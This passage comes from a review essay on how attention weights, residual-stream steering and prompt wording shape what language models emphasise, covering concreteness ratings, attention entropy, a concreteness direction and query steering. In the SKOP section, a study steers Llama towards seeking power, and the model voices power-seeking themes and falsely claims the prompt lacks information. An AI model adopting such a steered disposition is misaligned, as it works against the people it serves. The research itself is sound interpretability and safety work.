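In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on a similar task with one example of the rule. In a transformer, they found three first-layer heads that behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but the other two kinds of head did not appear. The model seemed to apply the rule by gradually changing the residual stream at the last position.

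For their main test, they estimated the average difference between the residual stream vectors for roles A and B at the third word. They then added or subtracted it in every layer to swap the word's role. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gave the answer required by the other rule. This intervention directly changes the residual stream, not the attention pattern.

The flip rate depended strongly on the training data. It was close to zero with 200 training examples and reached 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5% after training on two rules but 95% after training on ten. The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb also trained a network without attention, which received all the words as a single long vector, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs.

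So a network does not need attention to represent roles that hold across different words. But attention patterns may still matter in a transformer that has learned to use them. The prompts always had five words, and the network without attention had direct access to each word in a fixed position. In this respect, the task resembles those that models with fixed attention patterns can do.

### Sensitivity to content and to relations

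Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked whether models answer everyday questions by using general relations or by responding to particular content. One of their problems begins, "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around." The painting is still north of Ali after the turn, as a mountain or a city would be. Yet both people and models did better on such questions about distant things, such as cities, than about nearby ones, such as paintings.

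They changed each problem in two ways. Replacing "North" with "South" changes the relation and the correct answer, while replacing "painting" with "mountain" changes only the content. They ran a model on the original and altered prompts, copied one head's output from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much the gap between the logits of the two possible answers changed. Heads that responded more to a changed relation were abstraction-sensitive, and those that responded more to changed content were content-sensitive.

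They then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measured how well the model's answers matched human accuracy across the problems. In Gemma-4-12B, removing content-sensitive heads reduced the match much more than removing abstraction-sensitive heads or random ones. The same pattern appeared across the 15 models they tested. Removing content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate.

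Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people in this task because both rely on matching patterns of content. The comparison with random heads supports a special role for content-sensitive heads, but the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, and the random heads were not matched to them by layer. Removing an early head can disrupt more of the later computation, which might explain part of the difference.

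As in the work on symbol abstraction heads, both the search and the removal changed head outputs. A content-sensitive head may well have the same attention pattern in both versions of a problem, since "painting" and "mountain" are in the same place in the sentence. Any difference in its output would then come from the values. Copying the attention weights and the values separately between the two prompts would show whether it does.

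## Abstract and concrete words

A model's choice between an abstract word like "justice" and a concrete word like "stone" is a matter of output emphasis. Studying that choice requires a score for how abstract or concrete each word is. Psychologists have collected such scores from people since the 1960s, and AI researchers now use them to study language models.

### How people rate words

The most widely used English ratings come from *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, by Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014). They asked more than 4,000 people in the United States to rate words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The instructions defined a concrete word as one that refers to something a person can experience directly through the senses or action. A person can explain "couch" by pointing to a couch, but needs other words to explain "justice". About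 25 people rated each word, and the published list contains the 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions that at least 85% of raters knew.

The ratings have a correlation of 0.92 with an older, smaller set, but some would mislead a program that used them to score a model's text. Although the instructions mentioned all the senses, raters seem to have thought mostly of sight and touch, giving "deafening" 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69. They rated "sailing" 4.17 and "loving" 1.73, although more of them had probably experienced love than sailing.

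Each word also has only one rating, whatever it means in a particular sentence. "Can" is rated 4.55, presumably because people thought of a tin, so a program that scored every word would score the "can" in "we can agree" as highly concrete. "Their" is rated 3.34, well above "equality" at 1.41. Scoring only the nouns avoids many of these errors.

### Whether abstract words need more context

People process concrete words faster than abstract ones and remember them more easily. One explanation, dual-coding theory, is that a concrete word activates a memory of perception as well as a verbal one. Another, context availability theory, is that people find it harder to think of a context for an abstract word and so depend more on the context they are given. *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words* illustrates this dependence with the word "life", which readers can interpret only from the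 rest of the sentence. An insect clings to life, a play comes to life in the second act, and a judge gives an offender life.

Bechtold, Bellebaum and colleagues (2021) tested the second theory with German speakers in *Corroborating behavioral evidence for the interplay of representational richness and semantic control*. Participants read two short sentences, then saw a word and picked its closest synonym from three options. In the experiment where the sentences never contained the word, people answered faster after relevant sentences than after irrelevant ones, by about 90 milliseconds for abstract words and 57 for concrete words. They answered about 284 milliseconds faster for concrete words than for abstract ones after irrelevant sentences, and still about 250 milliseconds faster after relevant ones. Context therefore helps more with abstract words but explains only a small part of the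 difference in speed.

If a language model also needs more context to process "justice" than "bicycle", it might spread its attention over more of the text when it reads "justice".

### Attention entropy

Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, tested this prediction by measuring how widely each token spreads its attention. For the token at position $i$ in one head, the attention entropy is

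$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

A head that divides its attention equally among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

Roy and colleagues ran Llama models on questions from seven standard tests, averaged the attention entropy over all the heads in a layer, and correlated it with each token's concreteness rating. A negative correlation means attention from abstract tokens is spread more widely. They also tested versions of the models that Meta had trained further on images, though none of the prompts in this experiment contained an image.

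| Model | Average correlation | Lowest and highest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, text only | −0.12 | −0.32 and 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, vision | −0.16 | −0.31 and −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, text only | −0.02 | −0.27 and 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, vision | −0.10 | −0.34 and 0.08 |

The average correlations have the predicted sign but are small. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in entropy, and one of −0.02 for almost none. In the larger text-only model, the correlation was positive in 35 of the 80 layers, so in those layers concrete tokens spread their attention slightly more widely than abstract ones. Most of these small correlations are statistically significant, but with so many tokens even a correlation of 0.03 can be significant.

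The pattern did not hold in another model family: in Qwen2 7B and its vision version, the correlations were slightly positive and did not clearly differ between the two models. Roy and colleagues call this pair a successful replication in one part of the paper and a negative result in another. The correlations they plot support calling it a negative result. The researchers suggest that Qwen2's mix of Chinese and English training text may be responsible, but they did not test this.

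### Other explanations for the correlation

Even where the correlation is clearly negative, concreteness may not be the cause. Roy and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for word frequency. Abstract words make up almost 70% of the words people use every day, according to *Fine‐Grained Concreteness Effects on Word Processing and Representation Across Three Tasks*, so a difference between common and rare words could look like a difference between abstract and concrete ones.

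The scoring of unlisted words is another problem. Roy and colleagues gave unlisted names a score of 5 and unlisted articles, prepositions and similar words a score of 0, although the human scale starts at 1. Part of the correlation may therefore come from comparing grammatical words with names. A model often splits a name into several tokens, and the later tokens probably attend strongly to the earlier ones. This would give names a low entropy and produce a negative correlation even if concreteness had no effect on attention.

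Entropy also depends on how many tokens are visible. Its maximum at position $i$ is $\log i$, which is 0.69 for the second token of a prompt and 4.61 for the hundredth. The formula does not correct for this. If concrete words tend to come earlier in the questions than abstract ones, they will tend to have lower entropy. Dividing $H_i$ by $\log i$, or comparing words at the same position, would reduce the problem. Attention sinks also complicate the comparison, since a head that gives most of its attention to the first token has low entropy however it divides the rest.

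Even if the correlation held after all these corrections, it would be weak evidence about output emphasis, because a model chooses "justice" using the attention weights at the position before it, while the entropy at "justice" describes what the model does once the word is already in the text. The entropy doesn't measure input emphasis either, because widely spread weights don't show which tokens influenced anything. Roy and colleagues recommend following up their measurements with interventions on particular layers and heads.

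### Ravens and animals

Attention patterns can carry information about another kind of abstraction, the relation between a word and a more general one. In *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024) tested whether BERT's attention patterns distinguish word pairs with this relation from other pairs. They wrote sentences like "I like ravens and other animals", in which the second noun is a hypernym of the first, a category that includes it. For comparison, they wrote "I like ravens and other people", where the second noun is about equally general but wrong, and "I like ravens and other crows", where the nouns are similar in meaning but neither includes the other.

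The researchers recorded the attention from the first noun to the second in each of the model's 144 heads. From these numbers, a simple classifier identified the type of sentence 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It also separated any two of the types with 84% to 88% accuracy. Similarity of meaning alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

But true pairs appeared to receive less attention than false ones, and Regneri and colleagues suggest that high attention here reflects something like surprise. They also discuss the concern that the classifier may partly have learned to recognise odd sentences, since both comparison sentences are odd. They did not change any weights, so the attention patterns may have accompanied the processing of the relation without contributing to it.

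The result also concerns "abstract" in the sense of general, rather than intangible. "Animal" is more general than "raven", yet people can see and touch animals. *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task* makes the related point that even concrete concepts, such as "banana", result from abstraction, because people form them by generalising from many experiences. A head that helped a model move from "raven" to "animal" would not necessarily help it move from "raven" to "wisdom".

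In *Grounded and Well-rounded*, Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023) trained small transformers to write English captions for videos, using different combinations of the video, a Chinese caption and another English caption as input. Models that divided their attention similarly between these inputs predicted the same next word somewhat more often. The correlation between the difference in attention and the rate of agreement was about −0.28, but it was slightly positive when they compared models that used video with models that used Chinese captions. So attention patterns accounted for some of the differences in word choice but not all of them. The analysis did not compare abstract words with concrete ones.

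### Concreteness before any attention

A model's starting token vectors already contain information about concreteness, as the clusters in RoBERTa showed. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, measured how much this information contributes to the resemblance between models and people. They showed 40 people three German nouns at a time, from a set of 40, and asked which was the odd one out. They used the answers to estimate how similar people find each pair of nouns, then compared these estimates with the similarity of the nouns' vectors in five models.

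They then used linear regression to remove from each vector what concreteness could predict. This reduced the agreement between models and people by 20.6% on average. Removing word frequency, length or spelling similarity never reduced it by more than 7.6%. The result is more convincing because people had not been asked to think about concreteness in this task, although 40 nouns is a small sample.

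Attention played no part in this finding, so the finding does not support a link between attention and concreteness. Three of the five models were transformers, and Iaia and colleagues took those models' vectors from before the first attention layer. In GPT-2, the only one of the five that writes text from left to right, the vectors had no significant relation to the concreteness ratings. The experiment is evidence about how models represent words, and it did not measure input emphasis or output emphasis.

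### A direction for concreteness

The best causal evidence comes from Ghosh and Jiang's *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026). They looked for a single direction in the residual stream that corresponds to concreteness, then shifted a model's activations along it.

To find the direction, they collected 25,000 Wikipedia sentences containing nouns from the Brysbaert list. They gave a model each sentence and asked it to rate the noun's concreteness in that context, and recorded the residual stream vector at the end of the prompt. From these they took 2,256 cases where the noun had a human rating of at least 4 and 2,116 where it had a rating of at most 2. At each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the average vector for the second group from the average for the first:

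$$\delta_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{concrete}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{abstract}}$$

This gives a separate difference for every layer. To combine them, Ghosh and Jiang used a singular value decomposition, which finds the unit vector $u$ that lies as close as possible to all the differences at once:

$$u = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_\ell (\delta_\ell \cdot u)^2$$

They tested the direction $u$ on pairs of sentences that use the same noun literally and figuratively, such as a roof damaged in a storm and a roof on salaries. From the middle layers onwards, the literal use scored higher along $u$ in about 90% of comparisons. This held in four models from different developers.

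Ghosh and Jiang also measured the vector at the noun in ordinary sentences, with no request for a rating. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same direction separated literal uses from idioms and metaphors in 93% to 96% of comparisons. This makes it less likely that the direction represents the number the model is about to give instead of concreteness itself, which was a possibility because the vectors come from a prompt that asks for a rating. The direction did much worse on one set of metonyms, at 60%. In metonymy a word stands for something related to it, as when a church joins a movement, and its meaning often stays fairly concrete.

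### Steering along the direction

Ghosh and Jiang then asked each model to rewrite a sentence clearly and naturally, without mentioning style. While the model wrote, they added a multiple of $u$ to the residual stream at one layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha u$$

They pushed the model towards concreteness with $\alpha = 40$ and away from it with $\alpha = -40$. Two people judged whether each rewrite was literal or figurative. The table shows how many of 100 sentences changed from one to the other.

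| Model | Literal to figurative, unsteered | Literal to figurative, steered | Figurative to literal, unsteered | Figurative to literal, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 12 | 42 | 71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 10 | 45 | 68 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 9 | 52 | 67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 15 | 39 | 75 |

The effect went in the expected direction in every model, but it was much stronger towards literal language, where steering added 15 to 36 literal sentences. Models already tend to make figurative sentences literal when they rewrite them, so steering towards literal language strengthens that tendency. When the models were steered towards figurative language, at least 85 of the 100 sentences stayed literal.

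This is evidence that adding a vector to the residual stream can change how a model expresses something, but Ghosh and Jiang did not edit attention weights, so it is not evidence about them. They compared the steered rewrites with unsteered ones and not with rewrites steered by a random vector of the same length, so the experiment does not show how much of the change other disturbances could produce. A random vector seems unlikely to make sentences more literal in one direction and more figurative in the other, but it might explain some of the effect.

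The outcome also differs from the concreteness of the vocabulary, and the two can move in opposite directions. When steered away from concreteness, Llama changed "The factory was shut down in 1972" to "The factory closed its door in 1972". The second sentence is more figurative, but the noun it adds, "door", is concrete. Metaphors often use the name of a physical thing for something intangible. A program that averaged the Brysbaert ratings might therefore record a shift towards concrete words when the meaning had become more abstract.

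Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that concreteness and figurativeness are not the same, and that their direction may also encode other properties that correlate with concreteness. For example, if the Wikipedia sentences with concrete nouns had simpler grammar, the direction could partly encode grammatical simplicity.

### An experiment on attention and vocabulary

No published experiment appears to have changed a language model's attention weights and measured how abstract or concrete its words became. Head Pursuit, the nearest result on output emphasis, rescaled the outputs of certain attention heads without changing those heads' attention weights. Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods.

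Each prompt would contain several abstract nouns and the same number of concrete ones, followed by a neutral request, such as to continue the story. Each abstract noun would be paired with a concrete one from the same topic, such as "justice" with "gavel" or "travel" with "bicycle". More attention to "gavel" may make all legal words more likely. If more attention to "justice" has the same effect, comparing the two removes much of the topic's influence. Paired nouns should also be similar in frequency and number of tokens, and half the prompts should reverse their order.

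While the model writes, the experimenter would add $\log m$ to the attention scores of either the concrete nouns or the abstract ones. Values of $m$ from 1/4 to 8 would show whether the effect grows with the change. The main outcome would be the difference

$$\Delta(m) = \bar{r}_{\text{con}}(m) - \bar{r}_{\text{abs}}(m)$$

where $\bar{r}_{\text{con}}(m)$ is the average rating of the nouns the model writes when the concrete set gets the boost, and $\bar{r}_{\text{abs}}(m)$ is the same average when the abstract set gets it. If attention controls this kind of output emphasis, $\Delta$ should be zero at $m = 1$, positive above it and negative below it.

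Using a difference also removes side effects that both boosts share. In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019), GPT-2 and another story-writing model produced nouns that were much more concrete than those in human stories when sampling from only a few of the most probable tokens. With more tokens to choose from, the average concreteness came close to the human level. A boost that concentrated the model's probabilities might have a similar effect whichever words it strengthened, so the sampling settings have to stay the same throughout.

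### Measuring the words

The average should exclude nouns in the prompt and their plurals. Otherwise, a model that just repeated "gavel" would appear to have changed its vocabulary, when the boost had only increased emphasis on that word in the input.

The average concreteness rating should also be calculated for nouns alone. Ghosh and Jiang report that nouns on the Brysbaert list have an average rating of 3.52, verbs 2.92 and adjectives 2.49. If boosting attention led the model to write more adjectives, the average over all words would fall even if every noun stayed the same.

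An average can also hide what has changed. Brysbaert and colleagues found that the ratings have one peak among abstract words and another among concrete ones, so a text full of words from both ends could have a middling average. Reporting the proportions of nouns rated below 2 and above 4 would show this. Because fixed ratings misjudge a phrase like "closed its door", people should rate a sample of the nouns as they appear in their sentences. *CONcreTEXT norms*, a set of ratings for English and Italian words in context, offers a model for this.

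The experiment could be small. The standard deviation of the noun ratings is about 1. If the nouns in the model's text vary as much, about 1,600 nouns per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 at the 5% significance level. More would be needed because nouns in the same text tend to have similar ratings, but a small model can generate enough text in minutes.

### Comparisons

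The simplest comparison is to boost random tokens that match the chosen nouns in number, frequency and position. One random set could be unusual, so several are needed. The procedure Studdiford and Lupyan used for heads would also work for tokens. They took five random draws for each number of heads they removed, and excluded the heads they were studying from each draw.

Two further edits would show how large an effect is possible without steering attention directly. One would rescale the outputs of heads that promote abstract or concrete nouns, and the other would add Ghosh and Jiang's direction to the residual stream. The controls would be a random set of heads from the same layers and a random direction of the same length. A rescaling by 5 and an attention boost of 5 are not equal in strength, so the fairest approach is to tune the edits until they all cause the same loss of fluency.

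A separate condition could test whether the correlation between entropy and abstractness is causal. Dividing all the attention scores by 2 spreads attention more widely. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02. If wide attention favours abstract words, dividing the scores should make the nouns more abstract, and multiplying them by 2 should make the nouns more concrete. If both changes move the ratings in the same direction, the likely cause is general damage to the model. Taking attention away from sinks could cause some of that damage.

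### What each view predicts

If attention weights set emphasis in this sense, $\Delta$ should grow steadily with $m$ and clearly exceed the effect of boosting random tokens. It should also be similar in size to the effect of editing head outputs or the residual stream at the same loss of fluency. It would count against this view if $\Delta$ appeared only once the text had started to break down, or if it disappeared when the average excluded repeated words.

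To test whether attention weights are a poor guide to influence, an experimenter could rank heads by how much attention they give the concrete nouns, and again by how much those nouns contribute through each head to the logits of other concrete nouns (the attention weight times the match). The experimenter would then boost attention only in the top heads of each ranking. If the weights are a poor guide, boosting the top heads in the second ranking should have the larger effect, and boosting those in the first might have little more effect than boosting heads chosen at random. A large $\Delta$ from boosting all the heads would be compatible with the weights being a poor guide, because that claim is about inferring influence from weights and not about changing them.

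If word choice depends mainly on the information heads carry, $\Delta$ should be small even in mixed prompts, while rescaling selected heads should change the ratings considerably. Prompts with only concrete nouns would distinguish this view from the first view more clearly. A head can only mix information from the tokens it attends to, and few tokens in these prompts are likely to favour abstract nouns. Shifting attention from "gavel" to "bicycle" should therefore change the topic more than the concreteness, whereas editing head outputs or the residual stream could still make the nouns the model produces more abstract.

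In this last test, an attention boost that made the nouns more abstract would not show that the weights alone were responsible, because later feed-forward layers could still turn information from "gavel" into abstract words. To test whether they were, the experimenter could replace the boosted nouns' value vectors with their averages over many prompts and apply the same boost again. If the shift disappeared, it would have depended on the information in the original value vectors.

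## Whether prompts and steering vectors work by moving attention

People usually get a model to emphasise something by rewording the prompt. Researchers can also add a steering vector to the residual stream. Both methods can change attention weights indirectly, but it is hard to tell whether that explains the change in emphasis. A head computes a token's key and value from the same residual stream vector, so altering that vector usually changes both how much attention the token gets and what information it passes on.

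### Capital letters

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only the letter case of questions from standard tests. One version had the correct answer in capitals and everything else in lower case, and another had the answer in alternating case ("jUsTiCe"). They measured the answer's share of attention in the last layer, averaged over the heads. The table gives results in percent for five of their models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

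| Model | Attention: original | Attention: capitals | Attention: alternating | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: capitals | Accuracy: alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 29.6 | 44.4 | 21.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 29.8 | 45.1 | 22.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 24.9 | 32.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 39.1 | 41.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 52.7 | 61.8 | 52.9 |

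In all seven ordinary language models tested, both capitals and alternating case drew more attention to the answer. Capitals raised accuracy in all seven, but alternating case lowered it in five, so more attention to the right answer can accompany lower accuracy.

Changing letter case also changes the tokens and their vectors. Llama's tokenizer keeps "Running" as one token, but splits "RUNNING" into two and "RuNnInG" into five. In a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for text with a capitalised answer had an average cosine similarity of only 0.50 to the originals, and alternating case lowered this to 0.34. The values in the later layers must therefore have changed substantially along with the attention weights. The broken-up spelling may also simply have made the answer harder to read.

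Only the letter case changed, so it caused the changes in both attention and accuracy. But the experiment did not test whether the change in attention produced the change in accuracy. In a programming test, putting the whole prompt in lower case raised the share of problems Qwen2.5-7B solved from 11.9% to 17.0%, as much as the best use of capitals did, while attention to the target hardly changed. Some of that gain may be noise, but it suggests that case can affect a model in ways other than changing its attention to the target.

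The accuracy gains from input emphasis may come from a hint. A model that has learned that people capitalise important words could pick the capitalised option without understanding the question any better. Making the answer stand out is not enough to improve accuracy, which fell slightly in all seven models when the answer was in lower case and the rest in capitals. But none of the 15 schemes capitalised only one wrong option, which would have shown whether the models pick whichever option is capitalised.

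Dillitzer and colleagues also report that letter case has almost no effect on two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, but the evidence is weak. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.3% and Qwen3-4B-Thinking 3.7%, far below chance, which suggests that the test failed to capture their answers. Attention in the Qwen3 model also responded about as strongly, in proportion, as in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model. On ARC, a science test, alternating case raised the answer's share of attention from 0.6% to 1.0% in the Qwen3 model and from 6.1% to 10.4% in Qwen2.5-7B.

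### Telling a model not to mention something

An instruction not to mention white bears puts the words "white bears" in the prompt. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked whether the concept stays active inside the model, as it tends to in people who are told not to think of a white bear. They gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", alone or with an instruction to include a concept, to avoid it, or to avoid an unrelated one.

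They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept in the residual stream. With vectors averaged over all positions, the score in layer 1 was 0.79 when the prompt forbade the concept, 0.76 when it asked for the concept and 0.16 when it did not mention it. The higher scores are expected, because the average includes the words "white bear" themselves. The last position is a better test, since information about earlier words can reach it only through attention. At that position, the score in layer 3 was 0.67 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.39 when it did not mention it, and the gap shrank in later layers.

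Even this result may depend on word order. The request to include the concept scored only 0.37 at the same point. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's examples, the forbidding instruction ends with the concept ("Do not mention white bear"), while the request names it earlier and ends with "in the description". The last position may have picked up the forbidden concept early because the concept was so close to it.

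The same difference complicates the attention results. On average, a forbidden concept got slightly less attention than a requested one, about 1.0% against 1.2%, although Ramnauth and Scassellati had expected it to attract extra attention. In some middle-layer heads the forbidden concept got more, with the largest gap, 6.8 percentage points, in head 4 of layer 14. Heads that favour recent tokens could produce such a gap without treating forbidden words differently. With only seven pairs, the average difference from prompts that forbade an unrelated concept was too small to distinguish from chance. There is no comparison with prompts that never mention the concept, which would usually contain no such words to attend to.

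The experiment also measured output emphasis, as the similarity in meaning between the answers and the concept. Similarity averaged 0.285 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.273 when the prompt did not mention it. But forbidding an unrelated concept gave 0.297, so the small increase may be a general effect of telling a model to avoid something. The comparison is uneven because Ramnauth and Scassellati dropped answers that used a forbidden word but kept answers that used the same word when nothing forbade it.

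In this study, Ramnauth and Scassellati varied only the wording of the prompt. They measured the classifier scores and attention weights, and they describe their evidence as correlational. It is equally consistent with the model needing to represent a concept in order to avoid it and with the representation playing no role in avoiding it.

### What a steering vector does inside a head

The arithmetic is clearer for activation steering. Suppose an experimenter adds the same vector $r$ to the input of an attention layer at every position. The query at each position changes by $rW_Q$, the key by $rW_K$ and the value by $rW_V$. Multiplying out the new query and key gives the new score:

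$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \frac{q_i \cdot (rW_K) + (rW_Q) \cdot k_j + (rW_Q) \cdot (rW_K)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Luo and colleagues show that only the middle added term can move attention, because the first and last are the same for every token and cancel in the softmax. The middle term shifts attention toward tokens whose keys match $rW_Q$ well. The cancellation is not exact in models that rotate queries and keys to encode position, and it fails if the experimenter steers only some positions, because the other keys then stay unchanged.

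The change in the values adds a constant to the head output:

$$o'_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a'_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O + r\, W_V W_O$$

A vector added to the residual stream can also bypass the attention heads, so it can change what the output emphasizes even when every attention weight is held fixed. The finding about refusal in *What Drives Representation Steering?* is consistent with this.

Attention can still help a researcher find a good steering vector. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) extracted vectors for 512 concepts, including moods and personas, by comparing prompts with and without an opening sentence that evokes the concept. In each layer, they took the vector from whichever of the last four tokens attended most to that sentence. This made 78.2% of the concepts steerable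 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 49.3% for an earlier method that always used the same token and 61.3% for the best fixed choice among the four. The researchers used attention weights to find information about the concept, but did not change them to steer the model.

### Keeping attention on the important tokens

Luo and colleagues steered models by adding vectors to the queries in every head, leaving the keys and values of the same layer unchanged. This removes the constant term from the head output, so the vectors can act only by changing attention weights.

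Luo and colleagues found that steering often moves attention away from the tokens a head normally relies on. In a prompt of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically receive 80% of a head's attention. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards seeking power, these tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention in 31% of cases, counting each head at each step separately. The model also began to overlook facts in the prompt. When asked how much to pay for a $15 pizza delivery with a tip, it replied that the question did not give the price.

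Their remedy, SKOP, starts from the differences between the keys of important and unimportant tokens. It finds the main directions of these differences in each head, collects them as the columns of a matrix $U$, and removes the part of the query vector $r_q$ that lies along them:

$$\tilde{r}_q = r_q - r_q\, U U^{\top}$$

The new vector can still shift attention among the important tokens, or among the unimportant ones, but it can move much less attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. SKOP makes this correction in the 20% of heads most at risk and uses the original vectors in the others.

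On 100 maths problems, steering towards power-seeking lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%, and SKOP brought it back to 70%. SKOP also reduced the share of answers with false complaints about missing information from 11% to 1%. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they expressed a desire for power. The average was 1.15 without steering, 2.50 with the original vectors and 2.43 with SKOP.

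Luo and colleagues report that SKOP keeps more than 95% of the original steering effect. SKOP protects the important tokens' combined share of attention, mostly in a fifth of the heads, and lets other attention weights change. The remaining effect must still begin with a change in attention weights, because SKOP edits only queries. When Luo and colleagues removed the main directions in which keys vary, which comes closer to holding attention fixed, most of the steering effect disappeared.

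They also split each vector into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and applied each part separately to the high-risk heads. The accuracy column is an average over a common-sense test and the maths problems.

| Vector | Truthfulness score | Accuracy on other tasks | Important tokens lost at least 10 points of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% of cases |
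| Part SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, lengthened to match the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The kept part supplied most of the gain in truthfulness and caused about a fifth of the damage. The removed part also improved truthfulness once it was long enough, but it severely damaged other abilities. So different changes in attention can have similar steering effects but do very different amounts of harm. Luo and colleagues suspect that the useful changes are mostly shifts among the important tokens, but have not tested this separately.

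Steering affected input emphasis on long prompts. With 16,000 tokens of text, the unsteered model found a hidden fact 98% of the time. Query steering meant to make the model put its answer in quotation marks reduced this to 73%, and SKOP raised it to 88%. SKOP also increased the share of answers in quotation marks from 36% to 72%. With 1,000 tokens, the original vectors were slightly better than SKOP at producing the quotation marks.

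The maths problems provide more evidence about output emphasis. In one example, the model steered with SKOP worked out a pizza bill correctly, then added a remark about "strategic influence and wealth", neither of which the question mentions. Luo and colleagues steered every head in every layer, so small changes could accumulate through later values and feed-forward layers, and through the text the model had already written. A single head could not produce the remark by mixing the fixed values of a few neutral words. The example is some of the best evidence that changing attention weights can introduce a theme that the prompt does not contain. The maths test had no comparison with random query vectors of the same length, although general damage seems unlikely to make a model write about power. The test also did not count any class of words, so it does not show whether query steering could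 make a model's nouns more abstract or more concrete.

### When an edited token can replace a prompt token

Adding a word to a prompt and adding a vector to a token can have exactly the same effect for a single attention head. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves this for the case where an experimenter edits the last token $t$ of the original prompt instead of adding a new token $p$ after it.

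Suppose that with the longer prompt, a head gives 10% of its attention to $t$ and 30% to $p$. To replace both, the edited token needs 40% of the attention and a value that is one quarter the old value of $t$ and three quarters the value of $p$. In general,

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_{\text{edited}} = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

The other tokens then keep the weights they had with the longer prompt, so the head output is identical. The edit can meet both requirements if moving along some direction in the residual stream changes the token's score for the current query without changing its value vector. Such directions should be common, because value vectors have far fewer dimensions than residual stream vectors.

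The result applies to one head in one layer, with the other tokens' vectors held fixed. A vector built for one query also works for other queries that differ from it only in directions that do not affect the relevant keys. Longer prompts and edits to more tokens usually leave fewer of these directions. For any other query, the error grows at most in proportion to its distance from the nearest query for which the vector works. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, Zhu and Zhu found that the errors grew with distance and tended to grow with the number of tokens. They do not claim that prompting and steering are equivalent across a whole model or during free generation.

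This limited result bears on the dispute because, to imitate an added word, the edit generally has to change both the token's attention weight, which controls routing, and its value, which carries the content.

The theorem led Zhu and Zhu to steer only the start of a response. Across four models and five tasks, editing only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four, often kept much of the effect of steering the whole response and reduced accuracy less. In one case, a model steered only at the last prompt token wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse a dangerous request. The edit could also affect the format of a final answer given after long reasoning.

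Such an effect can last in two ways. Later positions can attend to the edited token, or the first words the model writes can influence the rest, as an opening "Sorry" would. Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not distinguish between these. Restoring the edited token's original keys and values after the model writes its first word would help separate them, because any remaining effect would have to come from the new text.

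The attention weight on an edited token also determines how strong the edit has to be. If four tokens each get 5% of a head's attention, an edit to just one of them has to be about four times as strong as an edit applied to all four to change the head's output by the same amount, as long as the edits don't change the weights much. When Zhu and Zhu compared several strengths on real prompts, the strength predicted this way gave the closest match between the head outputs.

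Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors to act on only a few prompt tokens. In a test of adding chosen concepts to answers, a form of output emphasis, these outperformed vectors that act on the prompt and every generated token. Bao and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to changes in the keys and values that the model stores while reading the prompt, which leaves open how much comes from each.

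### Dividing an effect between weights and content

Copying the weights and the values separately, as Jiang and colleagues did, may give shares that do not add up to the whole effect. If a token's weight goes from $a$ to $a'$ and its match with a word from $c$ to $c'$, its contribution to the word's logit changes by

$$a'c' - ac = (a' - a)\,c + a\,(c' - c) + (a' - a)(c' - c)$$

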